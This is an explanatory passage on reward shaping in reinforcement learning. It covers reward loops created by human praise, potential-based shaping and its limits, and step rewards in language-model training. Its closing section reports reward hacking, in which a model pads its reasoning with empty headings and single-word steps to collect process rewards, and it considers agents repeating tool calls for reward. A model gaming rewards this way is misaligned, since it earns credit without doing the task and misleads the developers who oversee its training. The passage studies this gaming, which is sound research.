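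Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every right move and nothing for a wrong one. Stepping back and forth still earns an average of 0.5 per move, but reaching the goal no longer ends all reward, so the agent can repeat the correct route and earn 1 per move.

An agent that looks ahead can also learn where the trainer wants it to go. Knox and Stone tested this on the robots that had reached the goal five times. They started each robot from ten different cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 robots at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. Then they blocked the usual route two cells before the goal. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one robot at γ = 1, one at γ = 0.9 and none at lower discount factors. The short-sighted robots had learned which moves earned praise, but not that the moves were meant to take them to the goal.

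The method is hard to scale up because the robot has to keep recalculating the value of every cell. In large tasks, agents mostly update the values of places near their current position. When Knox and Stone limited the robot this way, the median number of moves before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect praise was again responsible. Every cell started with a value of 0, and praise raised the values of the cells the robot had visited, so familiar places looked better than unexplored ones.

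However, the limited robot did better than the thorough one in a maze that had a pit and ended at the goal. Knox and Stone think this was because the limited robot was worse at finding the positive cycles, and comment that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it."

### Paying a dog to walk in circles

These experiments show that people create positive cycles, but not whether they expect a learner to accumulate their praise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this with virtual dogs on a small board.

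```
.  .  H
.  g  g
S  g  g
```

The dog starts at S and should follow the path up and then right to the house (H), staying out of the garden (g). The researchers showed 39 people 24 dogs, each making a single move. People responded on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to 1, a few treats, with scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5.

The researchers added up each person's responses to six separate moves that form a loop: up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. No one saw a dog walk the whole loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20. At γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever would be worth about 20, while the direct route to the house could earn at most 4.

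*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), the fuller journal report, records that 35 of the 39 participants thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. By their own account, a dog that wanted to maximise its rewards would have had good reason to go round the garden.

A teacher who follows one learner might notice the loop or give less praise as the learner improves. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve, behave perfectly on days six and seven, and walk the loop on day eight. Still, 24 of the 37 gave the loop a positive total reward, and the average total was 0.67.

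People had begun to reduce their rewards for correct steps by then. When the researchers added seven perfect days before the loop, the average total fell to 0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero. So people tend to raise the standard, as Skinner advised, but slowly. An agent that explores while it trains could find the loop long before then. People were also still giving some praise for correct steps on the last day, so other loops may have remained.

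### Praise that means "correct"

Ho and colleagues conclude that people mainly use rewards to tell a learner that an action is correct. On this view, praising the same correct step on every lap is no more a mistake than marking the same right answer correct twice. Repeated praise causes a problem only when the learner treats it as reward to accumulate.

People apparently used even physical rewards, such as biscuits, as messages. To test this, the researchers gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one. In the physical group, 36 people gave feedback that contained a positive cycle, compared with 35 in the verbal group.

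Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that the lessons of feedback last only if learners treat it as guidance on how to act, not just as a reward to collect. They describe a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work. A learner who wrote that way only for the praise would have no reason to continue.

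The explanation doesn't fit everyone, though. In the 2015 experiment with single moves, 17 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 17 rewarded almost any move onto the path, even one that led away from the house. This second approach creates an even easier loop, since a dog can earn praise on every step by walking back and forth along the path. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback that suited a learner trying to maximise its rewards.

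### Two remedies and what they give up

An agent that considers only the immediate reward has no reason to follow a loop for the rewards it would collect later. Researchers had moved towards this remedy before anyone explained why it helped. Knox and Stone found that all but one of the earlier systems trained by people used discount factors of 0.9 or less. The exception used 0.99 but took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

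A short-sighted agent needs feedback that favours the right action in every situation, so the trainer has to manage its behaviour in detail. The agent may also get lost when its usual route closes, as the blocked maze showed. Knox and Stone nevertheless recommended short-sighted learning for practical uses at the time. For research into more capable agents, they suggested tasks that don't end.

The other remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about which action is right. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes one such method, Advise, which assumes the trainer is correct with some fixed probability.

 

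Suppose the trainer's feedback is right with probability 0.8, and the agent starts with even odds that a move is right. Each praise multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each scolding divides them by 4. After three praises and one scolding, the odds are 16 to 1. Further praise makes the agent more certain but adds nothing to its reward. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, allowing for the trainer's mistakes helped Advise outperform other methods on simulated feedback. Methods like Advise also leave the reward function unchanged, which is why they generally do better than methods that add feedback to the reward, according to *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019).

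The trainer's idea of the right action then limits the agent's behaviour. If the trainer doesn't know about a shortcut and praises the long way round, the agent will learn the longer route. This remedy also wouldn't fully help the dogs whose trainers praised every step on the path, because that feedback marks both directions as correct.

The same action can earn praise or criticism depending on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people watched a virtual dog take the first step of a safe but roundabout route and responded on a scale from −50 to 50. The average response was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had always taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route. People were judging the step partly by whether it improved on the dog's usual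 behaviour.

A method that treats human feedback as a fixed score can learn the wrong behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a TAMER-controlled robot many rewards in quick succession to teach it to stay still near a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it moved forward. One reward was less than the robot had come to predict for staying, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for moving.

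In COACH, the researchers' own method, feedback makes the latest actions more or less likely, so any praise strengthens the behaviour. A trainer used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but that trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked.

### Adding up judgements by mistake

A program can make the same mistake with the advantages it learns from people's choices between clips, if training treats these scores as rewards and adds them up. This does no harm as long as the best action in every state scores exactly 0. But, as Knox and colleagues point out, comparisons between clips of equal length can't establish that it does. Adding the same number to every score leaves all those comparisons unchanged.

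Suppose every move an agent makes before reaching its goal has a true reward of −1, with no discounting. The exact advantage is 0 for a step closer, −1 for bumping into a wall and −2 for a step away. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, they become 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action still walks straight to the goal. An agent that maximises the sum of the scores never arrives, because it can earn 0.5 per move forever by bumping into the wall.

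Knox and colleagues compared these two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. Their performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict the better agent from the best loop's total score and whether the task was meant to end. An agent that adds up scores avoids ending the episode when that total is positive and tries to end it when the total is negative.

When the clips included time after the end of an episode, with the reward there fixed at 0, the best scores moved closer to 0 but didn't reach it. The researchers could also have subtracted the best score in each state from every score in that state, but they advise against this in practice because it could change the best policy if people had in fact judged the clips by reward.

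The simplest solution is to take the highest-scoring action at each step and never add up the scores. Knox and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Meta in effect did this when they fine-tuned ChatGPT and Llama 2, by treating each reply as a separate decision with a discount factor of 0. If developers instead summed the same scores over a whole conversation, an arbitrary constant added to every score could teach the model to prolong conversations or cut them short.

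## Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and its limits

In most of the loops described so far, the agent earns a reward for an advance and keeps it after going back. Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent gains the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the potential of the state it leaves. A theorem guarantees that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal, even if the potentials are badly wrong, provided the designer meets a few conditions.

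### The bicycle on a line

Klassen applies the idea to the bicycle example, in which the agent earned more reward by riding back and forth than by reaching its goal. The number below each position is its potential.

```
 A    B    C    D    G
−9   −6   −3    0    0
```

(Klassen's own potentials are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9. Subtracting 9 from each leaves every difference the same and gives the goal a potential of 0, which will matter later.)

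The task has no discounting, so moving from A to B still earns 2, but moving back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it does under the true reward.

Riding straight from A to G still returns 106, which is 9 more than the true return of 97. The extra 9 doesn't favour the direct route, because the potential rises from −9 to 0 on every route from A to G. An agent that makes 50 round trips first also gains 9 from the shaping, but it loses 100 on the trips.

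### Why the shaping terms cancel

Suppose an agent makes three moves, from s₀ to s₃. The table gives the shaping reward for each move, discounted back to the start.

| Move | Discounted shaping reward |
|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The positive term in each row appears again in the next row with a minus sign, so the column adds up to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a run of N moves,

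shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0, the middle term is 0. If the run never ends, the middle term approaches 0 as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect it because it depends only on where the run starts.

Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel on every possible run and so also on average.

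*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) works through this sum for runs that end. Klassen's account of the theorem instead proves it by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best Q-values. This shows that shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a, so the order of the actions in each state stays the same. Klassen adds that the Q-values of any policy shift in the same way, not only those of the best one. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the shaped reward therefore also falls 0.1 short under the true reward. This is useful in practice because trained agents rarely find the exact optimum.

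### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward that doesn't come from a potential may change the best policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. This means there is some task in which such a reward makes a worse policy optimal, but it may do no harm in the task the designer has.

On the bicycle's line, for example, a bonus of 1 for each move to the right can't come from a potential, because the shaping rewards on a round trip don't cancel. As the loop test showed, a bonus this small does no harm there, but the designer can't be sure of this without knowing the move penalties. The potential-based form is the one a designer can use without knowing how the task works.

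Grześ reaches the same conclusion by writing the search for the best policy as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The term added by potential-based shaping doesn't depend on anything the agent can control, so it cannot affect the best policy. Whether other shaping affects the policy depends on the task's transition probabilities, and Grześ points out that one could generate any number of tasks in which it does.

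Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the best policies, as noted earlier. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that do so.

### A step bonus as a constant potential

The theorem also explains the break-even figure for step bonuses. Give every non-terminal state the same potential, −b/(1 − γ). A move between two of these states then earns

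γ × (−b/(1 − γ)) + b/(1 − γ) = b

which is a constant step bonus. A terminal state must have a potential of 0, so the move that ends the episode earns 0 + b/(1 − γ). A step bonus of b is therefore sure to be harmless only if every ending also pays b/(1 − γ). With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that payment is 10, the amount a goal had to be worth before reaching it could beat idling.

The theorem requires an adjustment at every ending, including bad ones. If a robot earns 0.1 for each step it stays upright, it must also receive 10 when it falls over. This reward only cancels the incentive that the step bonus created. A designer who wants the robot to avoid falling should put a penalty for falling in the true reward. Similarly, a penalty of 0.1 per step leaves the best behaviour unchanged if every ending carries a further penalty of 10.

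Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that Sun and colleagues left out this condition on episode endings in their earlier study of constant reward shifts.

### What makes a good potential

Any potential is safe, but a good one should resemble the value of each state under the best policy. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on the grid of unreliable moves from the first section, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a cost of 1 per move. Since a move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and so made roughly 0.8 cells of progress, they estimated a cell's value as

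Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in rows and columns)/0.8

They compared agents trained with this potential, with half of it and with no shaping. The shaped agents learned faster.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. This is a safe way to reward an intermediate step. An agent that stops after the first flag earns nothing more from the shaping, because its potential no longer changes, and it loses 1 for every step it waits. The agent on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge could keep collecting.

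If the potential equals the true value of each state, the best return under the shaped reward is 0 from every state. In a task with no randomness, the shaped reward for a move is then its optimal advantage, the score from an earlier section that is 0 for the best move and negative for any other. This also shows why Knox and colleagues could use the exact advantage as a reward without changing the best policies. It isn't a practical way to design a reward, because a designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent.

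### The same thing as a better first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based shaping, and its table starts at 0. The other gets no shaping, but all its entries for a state s start at Φ(s). When both experience the same move, the bracket in the first agent's update is

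r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's entries are higher by Φ(s) and Φ(s′), so its bracket contains the same terms. The two tables therefore change by the same amount at every step and always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents rank the actions identically. They behave alike under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on differences between entries, as nearly all commonly used rules do.

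The small board from the first section shows why this helps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each cell's potential is its true value, which is 10 next to the goal, 9 two moves away and 8.1 three moves away. An unshaped agent whose table starts at these values steps the wrong way when it is two moves from the goal. The target for its update is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so with a step size of 0.1, the entry for that move falls from 9 to 8.83. The entry for a correct move stays at 9. After one mistake the agent prefers another move, even if it has never reached the goal. If the table had started at 0, the agent would have learned nothing from the same mistake.

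Wiewiora recommends that designers who store values in a table set the initial values to the potentials instead of using shaping. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and the values cannot be stored in a table. The equivalence also makes the theorem less surprising, because the potentials act as a first guess. That guess can speed up or slow down learning, but the agent keeps correcting it from experience.

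### Endings and discounts

The proof requires a potential of 0 wherever a run ends. Grześ shows what can happen otherwise, using an agent that can move from one state to either of two endings. The first ending has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

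Grześ had earlier suggested paying no shaping reward on the last move. That isn't enough, because the states just before the endings can have different potentials too. Setting the potential of both endings to 0 makes the last move take back whatever the agent had gained on the way. (Some training methods for language models keep the final potential on purpose, as the next section describes.)

The rule also applies to episodes that end because time runs out. The potential of the cell where such an episode ends must count as 0 for that episode, though the cell can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

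The discount factor in the shaping must also match the one the agent learns with, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note. Suppose a designer leaves it out and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless. The rest is a step bonus for being in a state with a high potential.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 40, the cell next to it has a potential of 50 and γ is 0.99. If the shaping reward leaves out the discount, entering the goal gives a total reward of 40 − 50 = −10 and waiting beside it gives 0, so the agent waits. If the shaping reward includes the discount, each step of waiting gives 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. Waiting forever then adds up to −50, which is worse than the −10 for entering, so the agent enters the goal.

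### Potentials that change

A designer may want to improve the potentials while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if the shaping uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent reached s, and t′ is the time when it reached s′. Suppose there is no discounting, and a cell's potential is 2 when the agent enters and rises to 5 before it leaves. The agent gained 2 on entering, so it must lose 2 on leaving for the terms to cancel. If the program looked up the potential again and subtracted 5, the agent would have a net loss of 3 from passing through the cell.

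Step bonuses in undiscounted tasks can be written as potential-based shaping. If the potential rises by b on every step, wherever the agent is, the agent receives a bonus of b per step. When the episode ends, the potential returns to 0, and this drop cancels all the bonuses.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that were uninformative or misleading. An agent had to find its way through a maze whose best route took 41 steps. In one version, each cell got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the potential was random but tended to be higher farther from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, agents with either kind of shaping learned the 41-step route, but they took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

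If the potentials change during learning, shaping is no longer equivalent to a first guess, because the table's starting values are set before the changes happen. The guarantee is also weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping preserves the set of *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which one the agents settle on. In a small coordination game, two agents without shaping learned the best combination less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they learned it more often, apparently because the shaping made them explore differently.

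Designers can also put *intrinsic motivation* rewards, such as bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states, into a potential-based form. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) did this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. It prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy in the Cliff Walking task and in DoorKey, the key-and-door task from an earlier section.

### Turning advice into potentials

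Advice usually concerns actions, for example "go right here", whereas a potential scores states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method to potentials that depend on both:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The obvious way to use this formula fails. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, describe an expert who gives the recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. Without discounting, taking the advice earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the shaping punishes the agent for doing what the expert wanted.

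Shaping lowers each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which now differs between actions, so it can change which action has the highest Q-value. To correct for this, the agent must choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This adds back the 1 subtracted from the advised action's Q-value, and the guarantee holds again.

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted experts to be able to write any reward for following advice and have the program find the potentials. Call the advice reward A(s, a). Their agent learns a second table, Φ, alongside its ordinary one, using −A as the reward. Once that table has settled, its entries satisfy, on average,

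Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the advice reward. They argued that if Φ starts at 0, the agent can ignore the correction when it chooses actions, and the best policy will stay the same.

The conversion was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and an extra reward for every move right or down. When that reward was added directly, the agent found a loop of moves that kept earning it and got worse with training. With the converted reward, the agent learned faster than one given no extra reward.

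However, the guarantee was mistaken. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice reward, the agent trains on the same total reward as if the designer had added the advice directly, and that can change the best policy. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that the agent must correct for the current value of Φ, not its starting value, which is right only for the first action the agent ever takes.

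The problem didn't show up in the original experiments because the expert's advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a grid of four cells, where reaching the goal was worth 1 and the expert gave a reward of 1 for moves away from it. Even with a discount factor of only 0.3, an agent that earned 1 on every second move would collect 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, more than the goal was worth. The agent never learned the best policy, even with more exploration, but it did learn it with the corrected rule for choosing actions.

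But the correction also removed the benefit of good advice, and the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes the entries in Φ more negative as training goes on. The correction adds the latest entry, which is more negative than the one the agent used earlier to compute its shaping reward, so the agent undervalues the recommended actions.

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary table from the true reward and the second table from the advice, then chooses the action with the highest value of

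Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Subtracting the table Φ favours the advised actions because Φ contains the advice with its sign reversed. The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent acts only on what it has learned from the true reward.

| Method | Finds the best policy despite bad advice | Learns faster with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Converted advice, original rule | No | Yes |
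| Converted advice, corrected rule | Yes | No, learns more slowly |
| PIES | Yes | Yes |

With good advice, PIES helped only a little on the four-cell grid, which is already easy, and more clearly on the 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because on the four-cell grid the researchers set C to 5 for the bad advice, so its influence ended after a few episodes, and to 50 for the good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. A poor choice will only slow learning, though, because the influence of the advice still ends.

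PIES works much like the guidance described in an earlier section, which steers exploration without adding reward. This result counts slightly against potential-based shaping, because the most successful way to use arbitrary advice safely was to keep it out of the reward.

### Dead ends

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that an agent will find it quickly. The most natural potential for a navigation task is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal. In a maze, this potential is high at any dead end close to the goal, even if the only route to the goal first leads away from it.

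A table learner can spend a long time in such a place. Suppose γ is 0.99, the step size is 0.1 and the potentials run from 0 to 1. The agent is in a dead end with a potential of 0.9, and the only way out is through a cell with a potential of 0.6. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent acts as if its entries in the dead end had started at 0.9. Each time it bumps into a wall, the entry for that move falls by only 0.1%. It takes about 405 bumps for an entry to fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and the dead end has three walls. The agent will eventually leave, as expected from the theorem, but only after about 1,200 bumps, unless random exploration gets it out sooner.

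In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, could get stuck before reaching the goal. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the agent reached the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from the goal. In one maze, an agent represented by a point that could move in any direction learned to follow a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five training runs. A simulated four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze did no better, because the wall stopped it close to the goal.

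Trott and colleagues' reward isn't strictly potential-based. Without discounting, it equals, apart from a constant, the total shaping reward from a distance-based potential that isn't set to 0 when a run ends. If the potential were set to 0, every failed run from the same start would receive the same total shaping reward. That would satisfy the theorem, but an algorithm that compares only the totals of whole runs would learn nothing from the shaping. The random-search methods that produced standing robots work this way, so strict potential-based shaping can't help them.

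A distance reward can also keep an agent from making progress when no detour is necessary. In another of the study's tasks, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. Early in training, when it acted almost at random, switching a pixel on usually made the match worse, so it soon learned never to switch any on and made no progress. In a similar building task in the video game Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

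The researchers' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, has the agent make two attempts from the same start at the same goal. If an attempt fails, its score is

min(0, distance from the other attempt's endpoint − distance from the goal)

If both attempts finish in the same dead end, the distance between their end points is close to 0, so neither attempt's penalty for missing the goal is reduced. An attempt that ends somewhere else scores better. Training always uses the attempt that finished farther from the goal, and uses the closer one only if it succeeded or the two ended near each other. This keeps the agent from settling in the dead end.

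With this method, the agent found the goal in all five runs in both mazes. On the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the way is farther from the goal than the dead end, success depended on a carefully chosen threshold for what counted as near. A designer with a map could avoid the problem by measuring distance along the corridors, but then a route planner could probably solve the maze without learning.

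### Scale and offset

Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents on a 25-by-25 grid and used the true value of each cell as its potential. Correct moves then earned 0 and all others earned less. When every entry in the agent's Q-table started at 1 or at −1, the agent hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. When the entries started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable.

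Their explanation is a short calculation about the first update. If every entry starts at the same value, Q₀, then trying a move raises its entry only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

With Q₀ = 1, correct moves earn too little to pass this test. Their entries fall too, so the agent keeps switching to moves it hasn't tried. With Q₀ = −1 and γ = 0.95, the threshold is −0.05, and some wrong moves pass. For example, a step in the wrong direction forty moves from a goal worth 1 earns −0.013, so its entry rises and the agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

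Designers can't easily choose the starting values of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which, as with the step bonus, changes every reward before the last by a fixed amount b. If the task pays r on each ordinary step, the right amount is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

A grid test with a reward only at the goal covered three starting values and several shifts. For each starting value, only the shift given by this formula led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

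The shift can cause problems when episodes end. When each step gave a reward of −1, the formula gave b = 1 for a table that started at 0. At γ = 0.95, any ending then had to give a reward of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, even when the episode was cut off after 250 steps. Some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. With the recommended shift, runs either succeeded very quickly or didn't succeed at all within the training budget.

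The size of the potential matters too. If the goal is worth 1 and the cell beside it has a potential of 5, entering the goal earns 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent is penalised the first time it succeeds. The theorem still holds, because the agent has already gained potential on the way there, but the agent may need many more visits to learn that the goal is worth reaching. Müller and Kudenko conclude that in tasks that reward only the goal, potentials shouldn't span a wider range than the goal reward.

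Small steps create a further problem. If a move raises a positive potential by δ, the shaping reward is negative whenever

δ < (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ

Suppose the goal is 400 steps away and the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1, by 0.0025 per step. At γ = 0.99, every step towards the goal earns a negative shaping reward once the potential passes about 0.25, which covers the last three quarters of the journey. The agent would lose more reward by standing still, so the best policy doesn't change, but an agent early in training may not have learned that yet. Negative potentials have the opposite fault, since small steps away from the goal can earn a positive reward.

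Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially, by the same factor with each equal step of progress. If that factor is greater than 1/γ, every such step earns a positive shaping reward. Over 400 steps at γ = 0.99, the potential would have to grow about 56-fold.

They also tested shifts on two standard control tasks, using a neural network instead of a table. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. Of the shifts they tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 reliably solved the task, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, the agent learned faster with shifts of zero or below than without shaping, but its score stayed near zero with any positive shift.

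Both tasks are small, and Jeon and colleagues observe that most studies of potential-based shaping have used gridworlds and other simple systems, while robotics has relied mainly on ordinary shaping. A robot designer who switches to potential-based shaping therefore has a proof that the best policy stays the same, but much less evidence about how quickly a robot will learn it.

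## Step rewards in the training of language models

A language model may write pages of reasoning, or make dozens of requests to other software, before a program checks the result and gives a reward. On hard tasks the result is usually wrong, so the reward is sparse. Developers therefore also reward intermediate steps, and models have learned to collect those rewards without solving the task.

### An answer as a series of steps

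The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or part of one). Each token is added to the end of the text, so the only randomness is in the model's choices. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Most training gives a reward only at that point, for example 1 for a correct answer, and uses a discount factor of 1.

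A single token is too small to judge, so developers usually score a line of reasoning or a tool call. A tool call is a request to other software, such as looking up a booking. The reward for such a step is a *process reward*. A simple rule can score a tool call, because the call either works or returns an error. Scoring a line of reasoning usually takes a *process reward model*, a second network that estimates whether the step is right. Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, a data set of maths solutions whose individual steps people had marked. Other researchers replaced the human labels with automatic ones, for example by letting a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer.

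Because the model decides when to stop writing, a positive score for each step acts as a bonus for writing more steps. Suppose every sound-looking line earns 0.9 and a correct final answer earns 1. A correct solution in five lines earns 5.5, while a wrong answer padded to ten lines earns 9. The loop test from an earlier section doesn't detect this because every token makes the text longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state, even if it repeats a line.

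### When every attempt fails

The present interest in step rewards comes largely from a training method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the others:

relative score = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the choices in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they vary, puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale.

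If every attempt fails and failure earns 0, every attempt equals the average. All the relative scores are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the chance that all G attempts fail is

(1 − p)^G

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt wastes 66% of its groups of eight because every attempt fails. At a 1% chance, it wastes 92%. One success in a group helps, but the failures all get the same negative score, whether they nearly succeeded or made no progress.

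Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, faced this problem with voice agents, which talk to a simulated customer and use tools to change bookings or orders. They added 0.1 to the reward for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one. They illustrate the effect with four hypothetical failed attempts that earn 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The table adds relative scores to their example, treating each attempt as having a single total.

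| Attempt | Reward for the outcome | Reward with tool calls | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| B | 0 | −0.10 | −1.52 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | −0.17 |

The model can now learn to act more like A and less like B, although neither helped the customer. In the actual training, only 16% of groups carried any information when the outcome was the only reward, compared with 99.6% with the tool-call rewards.

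Rewarding tool calls made sense here because voice agents often mishear details. The untrained agent misheard a name, number or other detail in 32% of spoken attempts, but got such details wrong in only 2% of typed ones. A call with a misheard order number usually fails, so the agent receives a penalty soon after the mistake and another each time it repeats the call.

The agent's success rate on a separate benchmark, τ-Voice, was 24% before training and 53% after. Fan and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on outcomes alone did on this benchmark, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the step rewards.

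The rule also lets an agent increase its return by making unnecessary calls, because it rewards any successful call, including a repeat of an earlier lookup. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and limit of 50 steps, an agent that did nothing but make successful lookups would get a return of about 3.95, while one that finished the job in ten successful calls would get about 1.87. Both figures ignore the turns spent talking. The trained agent doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since it used 5% fewer tokens per task than before, but it might have with longer training.

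### Padding the reasoning

Researchers who rewarded individual steps had already found that models padded their reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on competition maths problems. The model received a reward for a correct answer, and a process reward model gave it another for each step. It was less accurate than the same model rewarded only for correct answers.

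The model had learned to write more and more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote the headings "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, but didn't do the work they described. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji but still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole answer received a return of 146.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* picks a threshold η (eta) and replaces each step's score with

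min(score − η, 0)

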